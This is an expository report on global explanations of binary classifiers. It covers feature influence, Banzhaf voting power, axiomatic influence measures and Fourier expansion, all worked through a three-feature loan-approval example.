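# Feature influence and Fourier analysis as global explanations of binary classifiers

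## What must a global explanation of a binary classifier tell us?

A binary classifier is a function that assigns each input one of two labels, by convention +1 and −1. An input is a list of features, which are separate facts about a case. For a credit model, these might include a loan applicant's income and outstanding debt. A classifier f with n features takes an input x = (x1, …, xn) and returns the label f(x).

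A person can understand a decision tree with four branches by reading it, but not a neural network with millions of weights, and a firm may keep even a simple model secret. In both situations an outsider may still have query access, which means they can submit any input to the classifier and read its label without seeing inside it. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that many methods for explaining a finished model need only query access. Query access is more useful than a file of past decisions because the investigator picks the inputs and can submit two that differ in a single feature.

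An explanation of the classifier's general behaviour also needs a distribution of inputs, which gives the probability of each possible input. The function f fixes the label of every input, but any statement containing "usually", "rarely" or "on average" depends on which inputs are common. The simplest choice is the uniform distribution, under which all inputs are equally likely. It is a product distribution, meaning that the features are statistically independent. Real applicants do not follow a product distribution, since income and debt tend to be correlated, and this causes problems later in the report.

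### A loan classifier with three features

Suppose a bank looks at three yes-or-no features of a loan applicant. Let x1 = +1 if the applicant's income is high, x2 = +1 if their debt is low, and x3 = +1 if they have a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the applicant does not. Each feature is −1 otherwise. The bank approves the loan (label +1) if the applicant has a high income and also has low debt, a guarantor, or both, and denies it otherwise.

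| Row | Income (x1) | Debt (x2) | Guarantor (x3) | Label f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high (+1) | low (+1) | yes (+1) | +1, approve |
| 2 | high (+1) | low (+1) | no (−1) | +1, approve |
| 3 | high (+1) | high (−1) | yes (+1) | +1, approve |
| 4 | high (+1) | high (−1) | no (−1) | −1, deny |
| 5 | low (−1) | low (+1) | yes (+1) | −1, deny |
| 6 | low (−1) | low (+1) | no (−1) | −1, deny |
| 7 | low (−1) | high (−1) | yes (+1) | −1, deny |
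| 8 | low (−1) | high (−1) | no (−1) | −1, deny |

The classifier approves three of the eight possible inputs. The table is a good explanation here because it has so few rows. A table for 20 binary features would have 1,048,576 rows, too many for anyone to take in, so a summary would have to replace it.

A local explanation explains the classifier's decision for a single row. The applicant in row 6 is denied because of a low income, which is enough for denial regardless of debt or guarantor. The applicant in row 4 has a high income but is denied because of the combination of high debt and no guarantor. Both explanations are correct, but they have no feature in common, and neither describes the bank's policy. A global explanation summarises how the classifier behaves over the whole distribution of inputs.

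Many local explanations may not add up to a global one, though some methods try to pick out a representative few. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts from the set of all functions that the classifier might be, given its label at one point, and counts a local explanation at that point as informative if it leaves a less complex set of candidates. Several popular methods fail this test unless the function is already known to be simple. SHAP, for instance, gives each feature a numerical share in a single prediction. These shares are informative if the classifier is known to be a shallow decision tree, but not if it could be any decision tree. The theorems concern one explanation at one point, so they do not rule out informative explanations that cover a whole region, which Günther and colleagues recommend. But an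 applicant with one local explanation has learned very little about how the bank treats anybody else.

### The model and the world

An explanation of a classifier should describe how the classifier decides, even if it decides badly. Suppose that guarantors make no difference to whether people repay. The bank's rule is then a bad one, but any correct explanation of it must still include the guarantor, because rows 3 and 4 differ only in the guarantor and have different labels. Phillips and colleagues accordingly distinguish "explanation accuracy" from "decision accuracy", since an explanation can describe a model correctly even when the model's decision about the applicant is wrong.

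Researchers often read explanations of a model as evidence about the customers, products or firms behind the data. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or a similar method, LIME, and found that about 42.5% did this. They then simulated data in which they knew the true relationships. The explanations looked reasonable on average, but some got the direction or ranking of the effects wrong, even where the model predicted very well. Correlation between features made the explanations less accurate than any other property of the data did.

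Sometimes an investigator wants to learn about the world rather than the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast a bank's lending model with a search for the genes that govern a cancer's response to drugs. A refused applicant needs to know about that particular model, whereas the biologist would rather spread credit over all the correlated genes that might matter, including ones the model doesn't use. A method that suits the biologist can therefore mislead the applicant.

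### Three senses of faithfulness

Even if we care only about the model, calling a summary "faithful" can mean at least three things: that a reader can predict the label from it, that it lists exactly the features the classifier uses, or that a reader can learn from it what happens when a feature changes.

Prediction is the easiest to measure. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turn an explanation into a predictor and score it against the model on unseen data. Their simplest predictor adds up one curve per feature, each showing the model's average output at each value of that feature. They fit only an overall level, so any accuracy comes from the explanation. They also deliberately damaged explanations, and two established quality measures, which reward simplicity or concentration on few features, scored the damaged versions higher than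 the intact ones. Such damage is less likely to raise an explanation's score on a prediction test.

The same idea works for explanations in ordinary language. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used 18 language models as binary classifiers on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then had to predict the classifier's answer for a slightly different patient, first without and then with the classifier's own written explanation. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the classifier, all the predicting models were wrong even with the explanation. These explanations were local, but the same score is easy to apply to global ones. For example, the summary "the bank approves people with high incomes" gives the right label in seven of the eight rows,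 failing only in row 4. Always guessing "deny" would be right in five, so the summary closes two thirds of the gap.

Yet the summary leaves out two of the three features. A classifier uses a feature if two inputs differ in that feature alone and have different labels. The bank therefore uses income (rows 1 and 5), debt (rows 2 and 4) and the guarantor (rows 3 and 4). A summary can predict well even if it omits features that the classifier uses or includes features that the classifier doesn't use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses a well-known case of the second kind. COMPAS is a proprietary model that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's outputs, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too.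 Rudin objects that age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so the simple model could use race and match the outputs closely even if race is not a variable in COMPAS.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index. One version of SHAP, which fills in unknown features according to their correlations with the known ones, still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index. Another version, which breaks those correlations, attributed none to it. The second version is therefore better for finding out which features a model uses.

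A refused applicant usually asks about the effect of a change, such as whether a higher income would have helped. The loan table shows that the answer varies between applicants. A high income would have turned denial into approval for the applicants in rows 5, 6 and 7, but neither that nor any other single change would have done so for the applicant in row 8. "Income is the most important feature" may be a fair description of the bank and still be useless advice to the applicant in row 8. A global summary can at best report how often, or under what conditions, a change in income changes the label.

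Numerical attributions can fail even at this more modest task. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, such as SHAP, whose attributions for an input add up to the difference between the model's output on that input and its average output over a baseline set of inputs. It proves that, for model classes about as rich as neural networks, two models can have identical attributions for an input and yet respond in opposite ways when a feature changes. So a positive attribution does not necessarily mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution does not necessarily mean that the feature has no effect. Someone who predicts the model's response from the attributions alone may do no better than random guessing. This is partly because the attributions must add up to a fixed total, which has little to do with how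 the model responds to a change, and partly because the baseline brings in the model's behaviour on inputs far from the one being explained. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest repeatedly changing the feature and querying the model again. Influence, which comes next, is built from this operation.

These three senses are not equivalent. A reader who could predict the label of every possible input would have the whole truth table, and could work out from it which features the classifier uses and what each change does. A summary may get some labels wrong, as the sentence about high incomes does in row 4. Or it may get every label right on the inputs that occur in the data but be wrong on combinations that don't, so it can replace one feature with a correlated one without anyone noticing. Knowing which features a classifier uses is also not enough to predict its labels. The list "income, debt, guarantor"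 correctly names every feature the bank uses, but nobody could predict a decision from it.

### Why a strict explanation keeps almost every feature

We might hope to avoid these compromises by requiring certainty. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) study the natural candidate, a global sufficient reason. This is a set S of features such that any two inputs that agree on all the features in S have the same label. Smaller sets are better explanations.

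In the bank example, it takes all three features to determine the label. Income and debt nearly suffice, but rows 3 and 4 have the same values for both and different labels. The same is true of rows 2 and 4 for income and guarantor, and of rows 1 and 5 for debt and guarantor.

The example is typical, and the reason takes only a few lines. Suppose the classifier uses feature i, so that some pair of inputs differs in i alone and has different labels. If S leaves out i, the two inputs agree on all of S, and S has failed. Hence S must contain every feature that the classifier uses anywhere. Conversely, the set of all used features is enough. Take two inputs that agree on it and turn one into the other by changing the remaining features one at a time; since the classifier uses none of those, the label never moves. There is therefore exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, and it consists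 of precisely the features that the classifier uses. Bassan and colleagues prove this uniqueness and contrast it with the local case, in which the number of minimal reasons for a single decision can grow exponentially with the number of features. (Row 1 already has two of them: income with debt, and income with the guarantor.)

The strict explanation lists exactly the features the classifier uses, but it treats a feature that changes the label for one pair of inputs in a million the same as income. A trained network normally gives every feature some weight, and over a million inputs that weight will probably change at least one decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, acknowledge that global sufficient reasons often include nearly all the features, which makes them less informative. Yet people can handle only about four or five interacting variables, according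 to psychological research cited by Koriche and Bounia (2026) in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*.

The strict set is also hard to find. A fast method exists for decision trees. But for neural networks, and even for a plain weighted vote of the features, the 2024 analysis shows that checking whether a given set is sufficient is coNP-complete, so no method is fast in all cases unless P = NP. These results assume access to the model's internals. With only query access the problem is harder, because proving that a classifier never uses a certain feature requires the labels of all 2^n inputs. The feature could matter on any input left out.

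An investigator can use queries to estimate how often something happens, so the practical measures are averages. The influence of a binary feature is the probability that flipping it changes the label of a random input, so a feature that matters for only one input in a million scores close to zero and is easily missed. Relaxed versions of sufficiency similarly require only that a few features determine the label with high probability.

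Averaging makes the answer depend on who applies. Under the uniform distribution, "the bank approves people with high incomes" is right for 87.5% of applicants. If nine applicants in ten have a guarantor, while the three features remain independent and high income and low debt remain at even odds, the only combination on which the sentence fails becomes rare. The sentence is then right for 97.5% of applicants. The bank's rule is the same in both cases, and the strict explanation is still all three features.

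## How is the influence of one feature measured?

For a random input x, let x^(i) be the same input with feature i flipped. The influence of feature i is the probability that the two have different labels:

Inf_i(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x^(i)) ].

When there are few features and all inputs are equally likely, we can find this probability by counting. For each feature (income, debt and guarantor), the eight rows of the loan table form four pairs whose rows differ only in that feature. The feature's influence is the fraction of these pairs in which the two rows have different labels.

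| Feature | Pairs of rows that differ only in this feature | Pairs with different labels | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1–5, 2–6, 3–7, 4–8 | 1–5, 2–6, 3–7 | 3/4 |
| Debt | 1–3, 2–4, 5–7, 6–8 | 2–4 | 1/4 |
| Guarantor | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 3–4 | 1/4 |

Flipping income changes the label of every applicant except those with high debt and no guarantor, so its influence is 3/4. Flipping debt changes the label only for applicants with a high income and no guarantor, and flipping the guarantor feature changes it only for those with a high income and high debt, so each has an influence of 1/4. The total influence is 3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 5/4, which is the average number of features per applicant that would change the label if flipped alone. Rows 2, 3 and 4 have two such features, rows 1, 5, 6 and 7 have one, and row 8 has none.

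Under the uniform distribution, a feature has zero influence exactly when the classifier doesn't use it. The features with positive influence are therefore the ones in the strict explanation of the previous section, but influence also gives each a size. Different classifiers can still give a feature the same influence. Mittal's course notes, *Lecture 3*, compare a classifier that copies one feature with the parity function, which multiplies the +1/−1 values of all the features. The copied feature has influence 1, and so does every feature in the parity function, since flipping any one of them changes the sign of the product. Fourier coefficients distinguish these two classifiers and also give a second formula for influence.

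### Voting power and coin flipping

Influence began as a measure of voters' power. If we treat each feature as a vote and the classifier as the rule that turns votes into a result, a feature's influence is the probability that this vote decides the result. O'Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, credits the idea to Lionel Penrose and says the lawyer John Banzhaf later rediscovered it. The measure is usually called the Banzhaf power index.

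Banzhaf was concerned that the number of votes someone casts can be a poor guide to their power. Suppose four towns have 3, 3, 3 and 1 votes on a county board, and a motion needs 6 of the 10. Any two large towns can pass a motion without the small town, but one large town cannot pass it even with the small town's vote. The small town therefore has no influence despite having a tenth of the votes, while each large town has influence 1/2. New York's highest court accepted this way of measuring power in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, where it ruled against two weighted voting plans and required county boards to support such plans with computer analyses.

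In *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968), Banzhaf applied the index to US presidential elections. He calculated how often a state's bloc of electoral votes could change the national result and how often one resident could change the state's result, then combined the two. He found that a voter in New York State had 3.312 times the power of a citizen elsewhere in the country. Voters in large states benefit because a voter's influence under majority rule is about 0.8/√n for n voters, so it falls only with the square root of their number. A state with four times as many people has roughly four times the electoral votes, but each resident's influence within the state is only halved.

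The Shapley–Shubik index is closely related to the Banzhaf index. It is the probability that a voter turns a coalition into a winning one when voters join one by one in random order. If we treat a high income, low debt and a guarantor as three voters for approval, income does this in four of the six possible orders, and debt and the guarantor in one each, so their indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The indices always add up to 1 unless every coalition gets the same decision. Influences have no fixed total, so they avoid one of the problems that Bilodeau and colleagues found in SHAP.

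Computer scientists came to influence through a different problem. In *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, Ben-Or and Linial (1985) studied how a group can produce a shared random bit when some members may cheat. In the simplest scheme, each member announces a random bit and a fixed rule turns all the bits into one outcome. A cheat who waits to hear everyone else can choose the outcome whenever the other bits leave it undecided, and the probability that they do is the cheat's influence. A robust scheme therefore needs a rule under which every influence is small. Majority rule is reasonably good, but Ben-Or and Linial found significantly more robust rules. O'Donnell describes a rule called "tribes", which divides the members into small groups and outputs 1 if any group is unanimous for 1. With n members, its influences are of the order of (log n)/n,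 much smaller than those of majority rule.

Every feature can have a small influence when a rule nearly always gives the same output. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026), which credits the concept of influence to Ben-Or and Linial, gives the example of a rule that outputs 1 unless every bit is 0. Each of the n bits then has influence 2^(1−n), or about one in half a million for 20 bits. A classifier that approves almost everybody can have equally small influences while using every feature, so low influence everywhere may only mean that one label is rare.

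All of these calculations treat every combination of bits as equally likely. This is part of the set-up in coin flipping, where honest members announce fair random bits. Banzhaf defended the assumption for voting because he wanted to measure the power inherent in the rules. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state has little real chance of deciding anything, but that is due to how the neighbours vote. An investigator of a bank must likewise choose between measuring the bank's rule, using equal probabilities, and measuring its effect on the people who actually apply, using their real frequencies. In the previous section's example, where nine applicants in ten have a guarantor, using the real frequencies lowers the influence of debt from 1/4 to 1/20, because debt matters for fewer applicants. The influence of income rises to 0.95, and that of the guarantor stays at 1/4.

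### Features with more than two values

Flipping makes sense for a yes-or-no feature but not for one with several values, such as a person's age group. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, extended influence to such features and asked which measure follows from a few basic requirements, or axioms. They start from a dataset B of records that a classifier has labelled 1 or 0. Write v(a) for the label of record a, and (a with i = b) for the same record after feature i has taken the value b. Their measure is

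χ_i = Σ_a Σ_b | v(a with i = b) − v(a) |,

where a runs over the records in B and b over the values for which the altered record is also in B. Each term is 1 if the change alters the label and 0 if it doesn't, so χ counts label-changing changes. In the loan table χ is 6 for income, 2 for debt and 2 for the guarantor, and dividing by the eight rows gives back the influences.

For a feature with more than two values, dividing by the number of records gives the average number of alternative values that would change a record's label, not a probability. This average can reach 5 for a feature with ten values but only 1 for a binary feature, so comparing features by this average favours those with many values. An extension in the paper's appendix draws the replacement value at random, which makes the result a probability again.

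The symmetry axiom requires that a feature's influence stay the same when the features are renumbered or when a feature's values are renamed, such as by swapping "male" and "female" throughout the data. Under the dummy axiom, a feature has zero influence if changing it never changes a label in the dataset. Game theorists usually add a third axiom, additivity. If we add two classifiers label by label, a feature's influence on the sum must equal the sum of its influences on the two classifiers.

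Additivity, combined with the symmetry and dummy properties, forces every influence to be zero. For example, one classifier might approve only row 1 of the loan table and another only row 5, which differs from row 1 only in income. Swapping the labels "high" and "low" income turns one classifier into the other, so by symmetry income has the same influence, c, on both. Their sum approves everyone with low debt and a guarantor, whatever their income. Income is a dummy for this sum, so its influence is zero, but by additivity it is also c + c, so c = 0. The same argument works for any classifier that approves a single record, and every classifier is a sum of these, so all influences are zero.

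The Shapley and Banzhaf values for cooperative games avoid this result because they measure only the effect of a player joining a coalition. Leaving has the opposite effect. The renaming axiom makes joining and leaving interchangeable, so the two effects cancel and an additive measure is always zero.

Datta and colleagues replace additivity with a weaker axiom, disjoint union. Suppose we compare one set of approved records with two separate batches of denied records. The influences found with each batch alone must add up to the influence found with both batches together. The same must hold for one set of denied records and two separate batches of approved records. They prove that χ is, up to a constant factor, the only measure that satisfies symmetry, dummy and disjoint union.

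The proof first sorts the records into groups that agree on everything except feature i. Disjoint union lets us split the total influence into contributions that each compare the approved records of one group with the denied records of the same or another group. If the two groups are different, changing feature i alone cannot turn an approved record into a denied one. The feature is then a dummy and the contribution is zero, so only comparisons within a group remain.

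Suppose a group has w approved and l denied records. Because we may rename the feature's values, the group's contribution can depend only on w and l. By disjoint union, we can split the group into comparisons of one approved record with one denied record. There are w × l such comparisons, all with the same value c, so the group contributes c·w·l. Adding up the groups gives c·χ/2, since χ counts each pair once in each direction. The constant c must be the same for all features because renumbering the features doesn't change their influence. For income in the loan table, three groups have one approval and one denial and the fourth has two denials, so the sum of w × l is 3 and χ is 6.

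The theorem is only as persuasive as the disjoint union axiom. The share of applicants for whom at least one change in a feature would alter the label is also a sensible measure, and it satisfies symmetry and dummy. But it violates disjoint union because it counts an approved applicant once whether one or five other values would lead to denial. The two measures agree for binary features when every input is present. When features have more values, an investigator has to decide whether the number of label-changing alternatives matters or only whether there is one.

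Another limitation is that χ has no sign. *Assessment of the influence of features on a classification problem* (2021) applies it to simulated data with four features, gets 0.50, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and objects that these numbers don't show the direction of any effect. A bank that preferred applicants with high debt could have the same influences as ours. Datta and colleagues also offer a signed measure for a single value of a feature, which is the approval rate if everyone had that value minus the actual approval rate. For the bank, it is 3/4 − 3/8 = +3/8 for a high income and 0 − 3/8 = −3/8 for a low one. Additivity is not a problem here because the measure treats the two values separately, and their sum is zero, as the impossibility result requires.

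### Weights in a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and approves if the total reaches a threshold q. Its weights already look like a measure of importance, which makes it a good test for χ. Datta and colleagues let every feature range uniformly between 0 and 1 and replace the sums in χ by integrals. The result is the probability that the label changes when a random input receives a random new value for feature i. They show that this measure ranks the features by the absolute size of their weights. For two positive weights, the idea is to take the cases where the lighter feature changes the label and the heavier one doesn't, and to swap coordinates so that each becomes a different case where only the heavier feature does. The heavier feature therefore has at least as much influence. (There are ties if the threshold is so high that nobody passes, since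 every influence is then zero.)

Binary features tie in influence much more easily. With weights of 49, 49 and 2 and a threshold of 51, any two features are enough for approval, so all three have influence 1/2. Ranking features by weight also requires them to share a scale. Measuring income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds would divide its weight by a thousand without changing any decisions.

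We might also expect a feature's influence to rise if we increase its weight, but it can fall. Take a single feature x between 0 and 1 and approve if w·x is at least q, with w larger than q. The applicant passes if x is at least q/w. The label changes when either the old or the new value passes and the other doesn't, which has probability

χ = 2 · (q/w) · (1 − q/w).

The influence is largest when w = 2q. The paper's text gives the condition as q = 2w, which contradicts its own formula. With q = 0.3, a weight of 0.4 gives an influence of 0.375. Raising the weight to 0.6 increases the influence to 0.5, but it falls back to 0.375 at a weight of 1.2 and to 0.18 at a weight of 3. A heavier weight makes the threshold easier to reach, and once nearly everyone passes, a new value of x rarely changes the outcome.

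This behaviour is right for a measure of how often a change matters, but it limits comparisons. Influence can rank the features of one linear classifier by weight, but it cannot show which of two classifiers gives a feature more weight. If income has less influence in a bank's new model than in its old one, the bank may have reduced the weight of income, or it may have increased that weight and started approving almost everybody.

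### An experiment with Google's advertisements

Datta and colleagues tried their measure on Google's system for choosing advertisements, whose inner workings they could not see. Users could state their gender, age and language on Google's Ad Settings page, and Google used these settings to choose advertisements for them. Two genders, three age ranges and two languages (English and Spanish) gave 12 possible profiles. In each of 100 rounds, the researchers opened 12 fresh browsers, gave each a random profile, and collected the Google advertisements on the BBC's news page over ten reloads. They ran all 1,200 simulated users on the same machine so that differences in location or hardware would not affect the results.

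The browsers received 32,451 advertisements, of which 763 were distinct. To reduce noise, the researchers kept only the 55 that had appeared more than 100 times. Each profile had a list of 55 frequencies instead of a label, so they replaced the difference between labels in χ with the cosine distance between lists, which is zero if the lists have the same proportions. The influence was 0.124 for gender, 0.120 for age and 0.141 for language. They concluded that no setting had a strong influence on the advertisements overall.

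Analysing each advertisement separately revealed more. Language had an influence of 0.167 on one Spanish-language advertisement, compared with an average of 0.033 across all 55. The highest values for gender and age were 0.07 and 0.066. Google had served the Spanish-language advertisement only to browsers set to Spanish, so the measure correctly identified an obvious influence.

That check is useful, but it reveals little about the weaker effects that an investigator of discrimination would look for. A distance is never negative, so chance differences between profiles also produce a positive score, and the paper doesn't estimate how large the score would be if a setting had no effect. Datta and colleagues call the results "illustrative rather than informative". They also note that they counted advertisements shown to virtual users, which may not reflect what real people would click on.

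### When no two records differ in one feature only

The researchers could fill in all 12 profiles because they controlled the experiment. Records of past decisions are rarely so complete. Suppose a bank has records of a million past applicants with 40 yes-or-no features, all independent and evenly split. The expected number of pairs of applicants who differ only in a given feature is about 0.45, and if there is no such pair, χ is zero for that feature.

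This zero comes from how the dummy axiom handles missing data. Under the axiom, a feature is a dummy if no change to it *within the dataset* alters a label, which is also true if the dataset contains no such change to examine. Datta and colleagues acknowledge this gap and name an extension to records that are further apart as an important next step. In the published version, they write out the proofs only for datasets that contain every possible record, and remark that the general case is sometimes non-trivial.

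Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, encountered this problem in a set of 12,156 photographs of happy and sad faces. Each photograph has 2,304 pixels, and no two photographs differ in exactly one pixel. The 2015 measure therefore assigns zero influence to every pixel, even though only the pixels distinguish a happy face from a sad one.

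Their alternative, monotone influence measures, compares records at any distance. It explains one record x at a time by adding up a contribution from every other record y:

φ(x) = Σ_y s(x, y) · α(distance from x to y) · (y − x).

Here s is +1 if x and y have the same label and −1 otherwise, and α is a non-negative function that weights each record by its distance from x. The result has one signed number per feature. A positive number means that, among similar records, raising the feature makes x's current label more likely.

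Six axioms lead to this formula. Adding a constant to a feature in every record must not change the influences, and rotating or reflecting the data must rotate or reflect them in the same way. The influences must vary continuously with the data and stay the same if the two labels are swapped. If the labels of all the other records are chosen by fair coin flips, the expected influence of every feature must be zero. The remaining axiom, monotonicity, gives the family its name. Suppose we think a loan applicant's age counted against them. An older applicant whom the bank also refused must not weaken the evidence for this, and an older applicant whom it approved must not strengthen it.

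In this example, a bank refuses a 40-year-old with an income of 30,000 and a 50-year-old with an income of 20,000, and approves a 35-year-old with an income of 50,000. No two of them differ in only one feature, so χ is zero for both features. The measure with α can still explain the first refusal. If α is 1 and income is in thousands, the other refused applicant contributes −10 for income and +10 for age, and the approved applicant contributes −20 and +5. The totals are −30 for income and +15 for age, so a higher income appears to make refusal less likely and a higher age appears to make it more likely. However, both features change in every comparison, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of either one.

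But a bank that looks only at income, and approves anyone who earns at least 40,000, would make the same three decisions. Age gets a positive influence only because the older applicants here have lower incomes. Monotone influence measures can therefore assign influence to a feature that the classifier doesn't use, much as race could stand in for other variables in ProPublica's simple model of COMPAS. This never happens with the 2015 measure, because it counts only changes in one feature with all the others held fixed.

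Another limitation of the measure is that the axioms leave α open, and different choices can give different results. Sliwinski and colleagues used one over the squared distance for the faces. Monotonicity needs features whose values have a natural order, so it does not easily apply to a person's profession. The rotation axiom mixes features, which is reasonable for the brightness of pixels but hard to interpret for income and age. The measure also needs enough records near the one it explains. For one happy face it sensibly highlighted a bright mouth with dark corners, but for a tilted face, unlike most in the data, it gave no meaningful explanation.

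The two approaches agree up to a constant factor when the data are complete. Suppose every combination of binary features is present and α is one over the number of features in which two records differ. Then the sum of a feature's monotone influences over all records that lack it is a constant times its Banzhaf value, and so is the 2015 measure.

An investigator who can query the classifier can avoid the gap by changing one feature of a record and submitting the result. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick change inputs and observe the effect, and their method can change several features at once. Sliwinski and colleagues point out that some of these inputs may be nonsensical. For example, a classifier trained on the medical records of men and women might have to label a pregnant man.

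## What do Fourier coefficients say about interactions between features?

Influence gives one number per feature, which doesn't show whether the feature acts alone or only together with others. In the loan example, debt has an influence of 1/4, but it changes the decision only for applicants with a high income and no guarantor. The Fourier expansion captures these dependencies by writing the classifier as a sum with a separate term for each feature and each group of features.

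### Writing a classifier as a sum of parities

For a set S of features, the parity function χ_S(x) is the product of the +1/−1 values of the features in S. The parity of income and debt, x1x2, is +1 if the two features have the same value and −1 if they don't. The parity of the empty set is always 1. With n features there are 2^n parity functions, and every classifier is a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) · χ_S(x).

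The weight f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S, and the full list of weights is the spectrum. O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that such a sum exists by building f one row at a time. For example, the product (1 + x1)/2 · (1 + x2)/2 · (1 + x3)/2 equals 1 in row 1 of the loan table and 0 in every other row. Each row has a similar product. Multiplying each product by its row's label, adding up all eight and expanding the brackets gives a weighted sum of parities.

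The loan classifier has a shorter derivation because it combines two simple rules. Let g be +1 if the applicant has low debt or a guarantor (or both), and −1 otherwise. Then

g = 1/2 + 1/2·x2 + 1/2·x3 − 1/2·x2x3.

The bank approves if income is high *and* g is +1. Heckel, Schober and Bossert (2011), in *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks*, give the expansion of "and", which here is

f = −1/2 + 1/2·x1 + 1/2·g + 1/2·x1·g.

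Substituting the first formula into the second gives

f(x) = −0.25 + 0.75x1 + 0.25x2 + 0.25x3 + 0.25x1x2 + 0.25x1x3 − 0.25x2x3 − 0.25x1x2x3.

In row 4, where income and debt are high and there is no guarantor, the terms are −0.25, 0.75 and then six more of −0.25. They add up to −1, which is the correct label.

We can also calculate any coefficient directly. If x is uniformly random, then

f̂(S) = E[ f(x) · χ_S(x) ],

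where E stands for the average. To see why, multiply two parities together. Any feature in both sets cancels, because its square is 1, so the product is the parity of the features that are in exactly one of the sets. If there is at least one such feature, the product is +1 and −1 equally often and averages zero. If we multiply the expansion of f by χ_S and take the average, every term therefore vanishes except f̂(S).

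This average is also the proportion of inputs on which the label equals the parity, minus the proportion on which they differ. The coefficient of income is 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75, because "the bank approves people with high incomes" is right in seven of the eight rows. The coefficient of the empty set is the approval rate minus the denial rate, 3/8 − 5/8 = −0.25. An investigator can estimate such averages from queries (see the next section).

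### From coefficients to influence

Squaring the coefficients gives a useful accounting rule. The average of f(x)² is 1, because every label is +1 or −1. If we expand the square, all products of two different parities average zero, which leaves

Σ_S f̂(S)² = 1.

We call the sum of squared coefficients over a collection of sets the energy of that collection. By Parseval's identity, a classifier's total energy is always 1. In the loan example, income contributes 9/16 and each of the other seven terms contributes 1/16.

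A feature's influence is the energy of all the sets that contain it:

Inf_i(f) = Σ_{S containing i} f̂(S)².

The proof, which Bun (2022), in *Influence and Stability*, also sets out, uses the discrete derivative

D_i f(x) = [ f(x with x_i = +1) − f(x with x_i = −1) ] / 2.

The derivative D_i f is 0 where flipping feature i leaves the label unchanged, and +1 or −1 where flipping it changes the label. The average of its square is therefore the influence of feature i. In the Fourier expansion, the subtraction removes every term without x_i, and each remaining term loses its factor x_i. For any numerical function of the features, Parseval's identity equates the sum of the squared coefficients with the average of the function's square, which is 1 for the classifier itself. Applied to D_i f, it shows that the influence of feature i is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms in f that contain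 x_i.

The derivative for income is 0.75 + 0.25x2 + 0.25x3 − 0.25x2x3. It equals 0 for applicants with high debt and no guarantor and 1 for everybody else. The squares of its coefficients add up to 9/16 + 3/16 = 0.75, which is the influence of income. Debt appears in four sets with an energy of 1/16 each, so its influence is 0.25. The same is true of the guarantor. These are the influences we found by counting pairs of rows.

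The degree of a parity is the number of features in it. When we add up all the influences, we count the energy of each set once for every feature it contains, so

total influence = Σ_S |S| · f̂(S)².

Since the energies add up to 1, this is the average degree, weighted by energy. The loan classifier has energy 1/16 at degree 0, 11/16 at degree 1, 3/16 at degree 2 and 1/16 at degree 3. Its average degree is (11 + 6 + 3)/16 = 1.25, which matches the earlier total. A similar result holds for squares. For each applicant, count the features that would change the label if flipped alone. An exercise in O'Donnell's book shows that the average *squared* count equals the average squared degree, again weighted by energy. Both averages are 2 for the loan classifier.

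### Reading an interaction

A degree-2 coefficient measures how much the effect of one feature depends on another. For features i and j, it is the average, over all values of the other features, of

[ f(+,+) − f(−,+) − f(+,−) + f(−,−) ] / 4,

where the two signs are the values of i and j. This is a quarter of a difference of differences. Among applicants without a guarantor, moving from high to low debt raises the label by 2 (from −1 to +1) if income is high, and by 0 if income is low. The difference between these effects is 2. Among applicants with a guarantor, debt has no effect at either income, so the difference is 0. The average is 1, and a quarter of it is 0.25, the coefficient of x1x2.

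The positive sign means that low debt helps more when income is high. Debt and the guarantor are substitutes, with a coefficient of −0.25, because low debt helps less if the applicant already has a guarantor. The degree-3 coefficient measures how this substitution depends on income. For debt and guarantor, the expression above is −0.5 when income is high and 0 when it is low, so the degree-3 coefficient is half the difference, or −0.25.

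These signs depend on how we code the features. If +1 stood for high debt, every coefficient whose set includes debt would change sign, but the energies and influences would stay the same. A coefficient of zero doesn't rule out an interaction, because opposite interactions can cancel. In the parity classifier x1x2x3, for example, the first two features interact as strongly as possible for either value of x3, but the direction of the interaction reverses when x3 changes sign. The coefficient of x1x2 is therefore zero, and all the energy is at degree 3.

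### Features that push one way, and features that push both ways

In a monotone classifier, changing a feature from −1 to +1 never turns approval into denial. The derivative D_i f is then always 0 or 1, so its average equals the average of its square. The average of the derivative is the degree-1 coefficient f̂({i}), and hence

Inf_i(f) = f̂({i}).

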